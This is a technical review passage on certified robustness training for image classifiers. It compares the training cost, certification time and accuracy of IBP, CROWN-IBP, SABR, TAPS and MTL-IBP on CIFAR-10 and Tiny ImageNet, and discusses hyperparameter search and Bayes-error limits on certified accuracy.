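In the TAPS formula, t is the share of T that goes to the first part of the network, and K is the number of classes. Interval bounds on the first part take 2t. The second part needs a separate attack for every class, hence the factor K. If the second part accounts for 5% of T, then with ten classes and M = 30, TAPS takes 1.9T + 10 × 31 × 0.05T = 17.4T. With the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the same attack would take about 312T. Mao and colleagues use only one attack step there, with three restarts, which would reduce the total to about 42T.

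By these formulas, FGSM (M = 1) and IBP take twice as long as ordinary training, and CROWN-IBP takes four times as long even with loss fusion. Fan and Li were therefore generous to give all three a tick for efficiency.

### Predicted and measured training times

The next table compares the formulas with the times that Mao and colleagues measured for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At this radius they use ten attack steps and three restarts by default, but only one step for MTL-IBP.

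| Training method | Formula | Predicted multiple of IBP | Measured time | Measured multiple of IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2T | 1 | 11,000 s | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP | 4T | 2 | 21,000 s | 1.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 5T | 2.5 | 22,000 s | 2.0 |
| TAPS | depends on the split | | 33,000 s | 3.0 |
| SABR | 32T | 16 | 41,000 s | 3.7 |
| PGD | 31T | 15.5 | 64,000 s | 5.8 |
| STAPS | depends on the split | | 99,000 s | 9.0 |

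The formulas work well for CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP, but they greatly overestimate the time needed for long attacks. They also predict that SABR takes slightly longer than PGD training, whereas PGD training actually took 50% longer than SABR.

PGD training takes much less time than predicted, and the possible explanations are all guesses, none of which fits every method by itself. Mao and colleagues say that they use three restarts everywhere, and they list no exception for the PGD baseline. If that baseline nevertheless ran without restarts, the formula would give 11T, or 5.5 times IBP, which is close to the measured 5.8. But the same assumption would put SABR at 6 times IBP, well above the measured 3.7. Attack steps may also take less time than T, because they need gradients for the image but not for the weights, but this would lower the predictions for both PGD and SABR. A fixed overhead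 per batch, such as loading the images, would bring all the multiples closer together, but an overhead large enough to explain the PGD result would put CROWN-IBP at only 1.3 times IBP.

The gap between predicted and measured training time is wider at 2/255, where the default is eight steps and three restarts. The formula predicts that PGD training takes 12.5 times as long as IBP, but the measured ratio is 2.3 (28,000 seconds against 12,000). MTL-IBP uses the longer attack at this radius and took 36,000 seconds, three times as long as IBP instead of the predicted 13. TAPS took 110,000 seconds, more than four times as long as SABR, although it was faster than SABR at 8/255. This is probably because of where TAPS splits the network. It attacks five of CNN7's six ReLU layers at 2/255, compared with one at 8/255, so its ten separate attacks run through most of the network.

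MTL-IBP takes little compute to train at 8/255 because it uses a one-step attack. Mao and colleagues chose one step because more steps reduced certified accuracy. They point out that certified training leaves few unstable neurons, which makes the loss around each image smoother and a weak attack nearly as good as a strong one. However, in the search by Kaulen and colleagues, the MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 used ten attack steps.

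Training times in seconds can only be compared safely within one dataset and radius. Mao and colleagues ran CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and MNIST on an RTX 2080 Ti, and CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and Tiny ImageNet on an L4. IBP training on CIFAR-10 took 46 seconds per epoch on the 2080 Ti and 75 on the L4, with the same network and 50,000 images. The perturbation radius doesn't change how much computation IBP needs, so the difference presumably comes from the hardware.

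### Epochs and ramp-up

The next table gives the number of epochs in the two most systematic comparisons. The last column covers the example configurations that Kaulen and colleagues list from their search, in which the ramp-up could last anywhere from ten epochs to three quarters of the total.

| Dataset and radius | Mao and colleagues, total | Mao and colleagues, ramp-up | Kaulen and colleagues, total | Kaulen and colleagues, ramp-up chosen |
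|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 160 | 80 | 160 | 54–108 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 240 | 120 | 260 | 102–163 |

(Mao and colleagues list both ramp-up lengths under 8/255, but the shorter one is evidently for 2/255.) Both groups train for 70 epochs on MNIST and 160 on Tiny ImageNet.

These schedules are shorter than earlier ones. Kaulen and colleagues note that the original IBP method needed hundreds of ramp-up epochs. Cutting training from the 3,200 epochs of the longest early runs to 160 reduces compute by a factor of 20, which is more than the predicted difference between IBP training and PGD training with ten steps and three restarts.

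Early methods increased the perturbation radius linearly during the ramp-up. Recent ones increase it exponentially for the first quarter and linearly afterwards, which keeps the radius small for longer while training is least stable.

There is no single best length. For SABR, Kaulen and colleagues found that longer ramp-ups than usual helped on CIFAR-10 and shorter ones helped on Tiny ImageNet. They also allowed up to five epochs of ordinary training before the ramp-up, where earlier work had used at most one, and at 2/255 MTL-IBP did better with four or five. (They call these epochs the warm-up, a word that Mao and colleagues use for the ramp-up itself.)

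The same number of epochs can also mean different numbers of updates, depending on the batch size. Mao and colleagues use batches of 128 images on CIFAR-10, and Kaulen and colleagues use 512 to make full use of modern GPUs, so the latter's networks get a quarter as many updates per epoch. Kaulen and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that larger batches hurt certified training, but accepted this to train faster.

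### The search for good settings

Tuning multiplies the compute needed for one training run by the number of settings researchers try. Mao and colleagues ran a grid search over the penalty on weight size, the share of the natural loss, the training radius and settings specific to each method, such as SABR's box ratio. Kaulen and colleagues report up to 250 evaluations per benchmark.

Their own search used 300 trials for each method and benchmark, in three runs of 100. It used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next settings to try from a statistical model of the results so far. They were looking for a Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network matches or beats on both natural and certified accuracy. They then ran αβ-CROWN on the networks in the front, leaving out near-duplicates. The table shows the hours for CNN7, with one H100 GPU per experiment.

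| Dataset and radius | Training method | Search | Verification of the front | Verification per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 96 h | 226 h | 7 s |
| | CROWN-IBP | 318 h | 752 h | 27 s |
| | SABR | 227 h | 1,590 h | 52 s |
| | MTL-IBP | 237 h | 1,315 h | 47 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 159 h | 494 h | 14 s |
| | CROWN-IBP | 457 h | 202 h | 9 s |
| | SABR | 297 h | 518 h | 16 s |
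| | MTL-IBP | 340 h | 391 h | 12 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 758 h | 408 h | 16 s |
| | CROWN-IBP | 1,568 h | 210 h | 15 s |
| | SABR | 1,495 h | 888 h | 46 s |
| | MTL-IBP | 1,577 h | 208 h | 37 s |

The searches took about 7,500 hours in total and the verification about 7,200, which together would take 20 months on a single H100. The fronts contain from two to thirteen networks each, so seconds per image are a better measure than total hours of how hard a method's networks are to verify.

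SABR and MTL-IBP again took only about twice as long to train as IBP, with different code and attacks of up to ten steps without restarts. CROWN-IBP took the longest on CIFAR-10 because Kaulen and colleagues ran it there without loss fusion, and omitting loss fusion gave better networks.

Kaulen and colleagues used fast incomplete verifiers during the search and checked how closely their ranking of the networks in the final fronts matched that of complete verification. For IBP and CROWN-IBP at 8/255, the order was identical. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, where complete verification takes the most computation, the rank correlation was only 0.33 (1 would mean the same order), though this is a rough estimate from just ten networks.

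A shorter search of 50 trials per run would usually have come close to the final front, but it would have missed some important gains. On Tiny ImageNet, the area under SABR's front grew by 7% between the 50th and 75th trials. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, the last 25 trials added almost 3%.

### Certification and its time limit

Certifying a test set can take much longer than training the network. Mao and colleagues measured both, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

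| Dataset and radius | IBP, training | IBP, certification | MTL-IBP, training | MTL-IBP, certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2,100 s | 2,500 s | 6,800 s | 6,800 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2,600 s | 32,000 s | 5,500 s | 44,000 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 12,000 s | 130,000 s | 36,000 s | 270,000 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 11,000 s | 19,000 s | 22,000 s | 56,000 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 67,000 s | 4,900 s | 150,000 s | 5,100 s |

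On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certification took 11 times as long as training for IBP and 7.5 times as long for MTL-IBP. On Tiny ImageNet, training took far longer than certification. One reason may be that these networks misclassify most test images even without an attack, and misclassified images don't need to be certified.

These certification times are best read as orders of magnitude. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, 328 images were left unsettled. If each had used the full 1,000 seconds allowed, they alone would have taken 328,000 seconds, more than the 270,000 reported for the whole test set. Either some runs stopped early or several ran at the same time.

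Most of the verification time goes to a few images. Kaulen and colleagues tested this by cutting the limit for αβ-CROWN:

| Dataset and radius | Training method | Time limit | Total with 1,000 s limit | Total with shorter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 100 s | 1,311 h | 208 h |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 100 s | 1,585 h | 227 h |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 250 s | 208 h | 119 h |
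| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 250 s | 888 h | 445 h |

They describe the CIFAR-10 saving as more than tenfold, but the hours they report show a factor of 6 for MTL-IBP and 7 for SABR. Making the time limit ten times shorter can cut the total time by at most a factor of ten, and the full tenfold cut requires every image to have reached the longer limit. The two MTL-IBP totals imply that between 4% and 8% of the images needed more than 100 seconds and accounted for more than 90% of the original time.

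Kaulen and colleagues report in the main text of their study that the verifier's shorter time limit kept the same Pareto front, but in the appendix they claim only that it recovers most of the networks in the front. Certified accuracy falls under the shorter limit because slow proofs no longer finish in time. They therefore recommend short limits for choosing between networks and long ones for the final figures. If computing time is scarce, they would cut the verifier's time limit before the number of trials.

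They also argue that certified training should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of relying on ever longer time limits. Verification time matters beyond benchmarks because certifying each new image requires another verifier run, just as randomized smoothing requires new samples for every input. If the network needs branch and bound, a hard image may take minutes.

### Linearity grafting: cheap training, slow proofs

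Changing the network instead of training with a bound loss can save training time. Linearity grafting (Chen et al., 2022) replaces some of the unstable ReLUs in a trained network with linear functions that have trainable slopes and offsets. A linear bound matches a linear function exactly, so the replaced neurons add no relaxation error.

In the example network, replacing the unstable neuron's ReLU(x) with 0.5x + 0.25 makes the margin 1.75 − 0.5x. A linear bound then gives the true minimum of 1.25 without any relaxation. But the replacement also changes the classifier, lowering the margin at x = 0 from 2.5 to 1.75, so a grafted network needs further training. Interval bounds still can't verify the new network. They give a lower bound of −0.75 on the margin because they ignore the cancellation between the two neurons.

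Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, choose the neurons that contribute most to the looseness of the bounds:

1. Train a network adversarially.
2. Score each neuron by the width of its interval multiplied by its largest absolute weight into the selected neurons of the next layer, and take the highest value over a sample of training images.
3. Work backwards from the last hidden layer and graft lines onto high-scoring neurons that are often unstable.
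4. Fine-tune the network with adversarial training.

On a CIFAR-10 network with 17 million weights at 2/255, this method raised certified accuracy from 0.2% to 32.3%. Adding a loss that pushes neurons towards being always on or always off, a penalty on weight size, and the removal of small weights raised it to 51.4%. The method isn't reliably better than the original grafting, though. On MNIST, with similar additions to both, it certified 81.8% of the images, while the original certified 95.3%.

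Han and Kim also timed their method, without the additions, against certified training on a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They used αβ-CROWN with a limit of 300 seconds and measured certified accuracy on the first 1,000 test images. The verification times appear to be averages over the images that the network classified correctly and for which PGD found no adversarial example.

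| Training method | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training | Verification per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 61.47% | 49.50% | 77 min | 4.5 s |
| MTL-IBP | 71.52% | 57.00% | 183 min | 17.3 s |
| Linearity grafting | 73.16% | 51.60% | 39 min | 29.4 s |

Grafting took half as long to train as IBP and about a fifth as long as MTL-IBP. The comparison is fair only if the 39 minutes include the adversarial training in step 1. By the formulas above, a one-step attack takes 2T per batch, the same as IBP, so if the fine-tuning used such an attack, the time saved over IBP probably came from a shorter schedule. Han and Kim expect a larger advantage on bigger networks, but they give training times only for this small one.

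The extra verification time exceeds the time saved in training. At these average times, training the network and verifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 8 hours for IBP, 33 for MTL-IBP and 47 for linearity grafting.

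## How much accuracy and robustness each method achieves

CTBENCH is a good starting point for comparing accuracies, because Mao and colleagues trained the same CNN7 network with every method and certified the results with the same verifier. The table gives their figures for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. EDAC is a newer form of adversarial training designed to make robustness carry over better to test images. With ordinary training, CNN7 has a natural accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on Tiny ImageNet.

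| Dataset and radius | Training method | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0 |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% |
| | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| | TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% |
| | STAPS | 77.05% | 66.09% | 64.21% |
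| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0 |
| | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0 |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.77% | 32.59% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| | TAPS | 49.96% | 35.69% | 35.25% |
| | STAPS | 51.49% | 35.54% | 35.11% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |
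| | EDAC | 46.79% | 33.16% | about 0 |
| | IBP | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% | 22.31% | 22.14% |
| | SABR | 30.58% | 21.16% | 20.96% |
| | TAPS | 28.64% | 21.71% | 21.58% |
| | STAPS | 30.63% | 22.57% | 22.31% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

At 2/255, all four hybrid methods beat IBP and CROWN-IBP on all three measures. MTL-IBP certifies 64.41% of the images, compared with 55.99% for IBP, and its natural accuracy is 11 points higher.

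At 8/255, the hybrid methods' lead over IBP in certified accuracy almost disappears. MTL-IBP certifies 35.41% and IBP 35.28%, a difference of 13 test images. Retraining a network with a different random seed can change its accuracy by more than that. The hybrid methods still have higher natural accuracy, with MTL-IBP almost six points ahead of IBP.

On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP has a certified accuracy more than five percentage points higher than that of any other method. But CROWN-IBP beats the hybrid methods SABR and TAPS, so hybrid training as a whole has no clear lead.

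The difference between the radii fits the earlier evidence on regularisation. In CTBENCH, the networks with the loosest interval bounds consistently had the highest certified accuracy at the small CIFAR-10 radius, but there was no clear relation at 8/255. Mao and colleagues also found that adversarial training kept more neurons active at the larger radius than at the smaller one, but none of the certified methods did. They suspect that the certified methods waste capacity as a result. The evidence is mixed, because TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP on MNIST at 0.1 and still had better accuracy.

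The table also shows that networks trained to be provably robust are less accurate. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's natural accuracy is 10 points lower than EDAC's, and its adversarial accuracy is 5 points lower. At 8/255, the gaps are 25 and 6 points.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Most methods can trade some natural accuracy for more certified accuracy, or the reverse, so a table with one row per method shows only one of the balances each can reach. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts, which leave out any network that another beats on one accuracy and matches or beats on the other.

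For example, a network with 80% natural and 60% certified accuracy and one with 75% and 65% can both be on the Pareto front. A third network with 74% and 63% can't be, because the second has higher accuracy on both measures.

The Bayesian optimisation behind each front works like this:

1. Train networks with ten random settings, measure their natural accuracy and estimate their certified accuracy.
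2. Fit one statistical model to each accuracy. The model predicts the accuracy of untried settings and how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Choose the setting with the largest expected increase in the area under the front.
4. Train a network with that setting, update the models and repeat until there are 100 networks.
5. Merge the fronts from three such runs and certify the networks on the merged front.

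The area in step 3 measures how good the front is as a whole. The network with 80% accuracy and 60% robustness covers a rectangle of area 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Adding the network with 75% accuracy and 65% robustness increases the area by 0.75 × (0.65 − 0.60) = 0.0375.

SABR and MTL-IBP each had 14 adjustable settings, including the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up, the training radius and the strength of the attack. Kaulen and colleagues started the search without any settings known to work well, and set minimum accuracies so that it wouldn't waste trials on extreme networks. At 2/255, for instance, a network needed at least 60% natural and 40% certified accuracy.

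The next table gives the two ends of each front.

| Dataset and radius | Training method | Highest natural accuracy | Certified accuracy of that network | Highest certified accuracy | Natural accuracy of that network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26% | 54.29% | 55.99% | 69.18% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49% | 54.13% | 60.94% | 76.33% |
| | SABR | 83.10% | 60.03% | 64.49% | 79.90% |
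| | MTL-IBP | 81.54% | 62.82% | 64.61% | 79.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20% | 28.33% | 35.35% | 50.98% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43% | 28.72% | 34.78% | 49.73% |
| | SABR | 59.12% | 28.68% | 34.96% | 54.93% |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82% | 32.55% | 35.74% | 51.87% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24% | 20.79% | 21.82% | 31.92% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38% | 20.71% | 22.20% | 30.82% |
| | SABR | 42.27% | 23.13% | 28.86% | 40.61% |
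| | MTL-IBP | 39.80% | 30.45% | 30.67% | 39.75% |

At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front of best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy. SABR is best when natural accuracy matters most, and MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, but by only 12 images. The most surprising result is CROWN-IBP's 76.33% natural and 60.94% certified accuracy. These figures are almost nine and almost four points higher, respectively, than in CTBENCH, and close to the CTBENCH result for TAPS, which is three years newer.

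At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP are best at high natural accuracies, while SABR and MTL-IBP are best at high certified accuracies. MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is only 0.39 points above IBP's, and Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points from earlier results as insignificant. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP reached 94.00%, slightly more than the SABR and MTL-IBP networks they list.

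On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP reaches 39.75% natural and 30.67% certified accuracy, about four and three points higher, respectively, than in CTBENCH. The best distillation method reaches only 28.19% certified accuracy. Tuning helps SABR even more, raising its natural accuracy by ten points and its certified accuracy by eight compared with CTBENCH. SABR's low accuracy in CTBENCH was therefore mostly due to its settings.

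### What better tuning changed

Kaulen and colleagues trained networks in their own code with the published settings for IBP and MTL-IBP, and got accuracies similar to or slightly lower than the published ones. The gains therefore don't come from a better implementation.

Kaulen and colleagues found that the natural loss made a large difference for the two older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP. Both do better when training starts with a high weight on the natural loss and lowers it during ramp-up, a step that later work had dropped. The best CROWN-IBP networks at 2/255 also kept a high weight on the linear bound until the end, while those at 8/255 switched almost entirely to IBP. This agrees with the earlier finding that switching to IBP helps at 8/255 and hurts at 2/255.

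At small radii, the settings chosen for SABR and MTL-IBP enlarged the attack's radius by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.9. At 8/255, the listed MTL-IBP settings didn't enlarge it.

Kaulen and colleagues compared their full search with one that varied only the main parameter, α. They tested 20 values of α for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 and kept the other settings at values that experts had already tuned. The full search matched the resulting front at 8/255 and partly beat it at 2/255. They used CROWN instead of a complete verifier for this comparison, so some differences may not have shown up.

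The search may have disadvantaged SABR at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues allowed box ratios only up to 0.5, and the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy used that maximum. Müller and colleagues had used 0.7 at this radius, and CTBENCH reports a certified accuracy 0.38 points higher. On Tiny ImageNet, the best settings for both the box ratio and α were close to the lower limit of 0.001, so smaller values might work better.

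### Tuning on the test set

In certified training, researchers commonly choose settings using the test images. They are supposed to choose settings on separate held-out images and use the test images only once, for the final result. Kaulen and colleagues call choosing settings on the test images clearly problematic, but did so in their main experiments to compare their results with earlier ones.

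This inflates accuracies because the best of many results is partly lucky. Suppose 100 settings are equally good, but their measured accuracies vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest will typically be about 1.25 points above the average. Testing on new images would remove the part of this advantage that comes from the particular test images.

To check for this, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches, choosing settings on a validation set made from a random fifth of the training images and then certifying the resulting networks on the test set. The fronts tuned on the test set dominated the new ones for every method at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images. This overestimate also applies to the fronts in their table above.

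They plot the gap but don't give its size. If the networks in the second search trained on only the remaining four fifths of the images, part of the gap also comes from less training data.

Comparisons between methods in the same study are probably more reliable than the accuracies themselves, since each method had the same number of trials. Comparisons with older papers are less reliable, because a longer search has more chances to find a lucky result. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks from their 2/255 fronts with three random seeds, some settings dominated others on average, so the original fronts had included some lucky runs.

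### Using bound losses to resist attacks

Certified training is designed to make robustness provable, but a bound loss might also make a network harder to attack. In CTBENCH, SABR has slightly higher adversarial accuracy at 8/255 (36.11%) than PGD training (35.93%). This is weak evidence because the PGD baseline could have been stronger. De Palma and colleagues (2024) trained the same architecture with ten-step PGD and got 40.14% under AutoAttack.

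De Palma and colleagues asked whether bound losses can help when researchers tune them for adversarial accuracy instead of certified accuracy. They had noticed that training with more attack steps also lowers a network's IBP loss, even though PGD training never uses that loss. Lowering it directly might therefore give single-step training some of the benefits of a stronger attack.

They tested MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and a cheaper method of their own called ForwAbs. ForwAbs minimises

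attack loss + λ · (sum of the estimated widths of the network's outputs)

ForwAbs estimates the widths by starting with 2ε for every input coordinate and multiplying by |W| at each layer, ignoring the ReLUs. In the example network, both hidden neurons have an estimated width of 2, so the margin has a width of 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. IBP gives 5 because it includes the second ReLU, which cuts off negative values. The ForwAbs estimate is looser, but it needs only one extra forward pass, while IBP needs two.

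All three methods can prevent catastrophic overfitting. De Palma and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with FGSM. Without a bound loss or penalty, the network's robustness to PGD collapsed about halfway through training at radius 8/255 and by the third epoch at radius 24/255. With a large enough weight on the bound loss or penalty, it didn't collapse at either radius.

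With N-FGSM, the stronger single-step attack with added noise, all three methods beat five-step PGD training under AutoAttack at 24/255 and took less time to train. But using the weights chosen for 24/255 at every radius greatly reduced robustness at 12/255. Results were worse on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the methods prevented the collapse but lowered average robustness at radii below 24/255. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, N-FGSM never collapsed by itself, but adding MTL-IBP made it collapse at 12/255.

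MTL-IBP is hard to tune on deep networks because their interval bounds can be very large. At the start of training, the residual network's IBP loss was more than 10¹⁰ times that of CNN7. Exp-IBP is less affected because, with α = 0.1, multiplying the IBP loss by 10¹⁰ multiplies the Exp-IBP loss by only 10.

Plain IBP performed best on shallower networks with longer training. The next table gives AutoAttack accuracies for CNN7 after 160 epochs, with 95% confidence intervals from five runs. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs use N-FGSM attacks.

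| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 ± 0.30% | 7.13 ± 11.43% | 0.23 ± 0.64% | 0.02 ± 0.06% |
| PGD, five steps | 37.32 ± 0.71% | 18.19 ± 0.32% | 11.47 ± 0.29% | 5.52 ± 0.18% |
| PGD, ten steps | 40.14 ± 0.65% | 21.13 ± 0.60% | 15.14 ± 0.46% | 6.15 ± 0.16% |
| ForwAbs | 37.92 ± 0.08% | 17.61 ± 0.38% | 14.39 ± 0.16% | 4.31 ± 0.05% |
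| Exp-IBP | 38.44 ± 0.25% | 20.72 ± 1.54% | 14.79 ± 1.61% | 3.25 ± 0.44% |
| IBP | 29.43 ± 0.96% | 21.72 ± 0.68% | 16.73 ± 0.43% | 3.78 ± 0.16% |

On CIFAR-10, IBP achieved higher robust accuracy than ten-step PGD training at perturbation radii of 16/255 and 24/255. The confidence intervals overlap at 16/255, but the lead at 24/255 is clear. No stronger attack can reverse that lead, because interval bounds alone certify 16.56% of the images for the IBP networks, while AutoAttack already reduces the PGD networks' robust accuracy to 15.14%.

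The conditions are narrow, however. IBP was almost 11 points worse than ten-step PGD at 8/255, and it also did worse on CIFAR-100. An accuracy of 17% is of little use when random guessing among ten classes gives 10%.

Mao and colleagues also tested CTBENCH networks on handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as changed brightness or added stripes, which the networks had not seen in training. Certified training helped a lot with some corruptions, such as images showing only the outlines of the digits, and did serious harm with others. Both certified and adversarial training did badly when the brightness changed. A method's certified accuracy was only weakly related to how well it handled corruptions.

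### Does Bayes error limit certified accuracy?

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) argues that the data limit certified accuracy, whatever the training method. Some images are ambiguous. If 70% of the images that look exactly like a given picture show cats and the rest show dogs, even the best classifier is wrong on 30% of them. The Bayes error is this unavoidable error averaged over all images.

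Requiring robustness can increase the unavoidable error. Suppose the inputs are numbers, with class A spread evenly from −1 to 0 and class B from 0 to 1. A classifier that switches at 0 makes no mistakes, so the Bayes error is zero. But if an attacker can move each input by 0.1, the 10% of inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 can cross the boundary. Moving the boundary doesn't help, so no classifier can be robust on more than 90% of inputs.

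To estimate this limit for real data, Zhang and Sun spread each input evenly over the region the attacker can reach, which blurs the classes into each other. They prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, a radius of 0.15 raised it from 8.54% to 9.24%. Their estimate of the unavoidable robust error then has two parts:

- the share of blurred inputs that lie too close to a class boundary
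- the remaining uncertainty about the labels of all the other blurred inputs.

For the example with two classes on a line, this gives the correct limit of 90%. For Moons it gives 85.72%, just above the 84.24% that a SABR-trained network achieved. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it gives 67.49%, which Zhang and Sun compare with 62.84%, the best certified accuracy they knew of.

The result for CIFAR-10 depends heavily on how close together the classes are. In the line example, a gap of more than 0.2 between the classes would allow a classifier to be robust on every input. Some researchers argue that real image datasets are well separated in this way. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of a set of CIFAR-10 images. But they estimate Bayes errors of only 3.1% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images,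 so most of the 32.5% unavoidable error on CIFAR-10 comes from blurring the classes rather than from ambiguous labels.

Calculating how much the blurred classes overlap requires knowing or estimating how the data are distributed. Zhang and Sun know the exact formula for Moons, but for CIFAR-10 they use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each known image and adds up the bumps. With 3,072 coordinates per image and only tens of thousands of images, this estimate is very uncertain, and wide bumps can make separate classes appear to overlap.

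Their formula can also give a limit that is too low even when the distribution is known exactly. Suppose class A runs from −1.12 to −0.12 and class B from 0.12 to 1.12, and the radius is still 0.1. A boundary at 0 makes every input robust, so the true limit is 100%, but the formula gives 99.1%. This happens because the formula spreads some inputs into the gap and counts them as too close to the boundary. Certified accuracy concerns only the original inputs. The error is small here, but it means 67.49% is not a guaranteed upper limit.

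Robust accuracy also depends on how robustness is defined. Zhang and Sun also consider a stricter definition than the one used for certified accuracy, requiring nearby images to get their own correct labels. By sampling nearby images, they found that this definition lowered the robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network from 60.12% to 54.26%. They acknowledge that limits derived for the stricter definition may not apply to ordinary certified accuracy.

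Some networks' accuracy under attack is above the limit, but this doesn't disprove it. EDAC has 72.42% adversarial accuracy at 2/255, and the best network on RobustBench has 73.71% at 8/255, where the limit should be even lower. If the limit is right, more than 6% of the test images must have successful perturbations against the RobustBench network that no attack has found, and only a proof could rule that out. The MTL-IBP network that Ladner and colleagues list with 66.04% certified accuracy at 2/255 is within 1.5 points of the limit, so a modest improvement in training or verification could disprove the limit.
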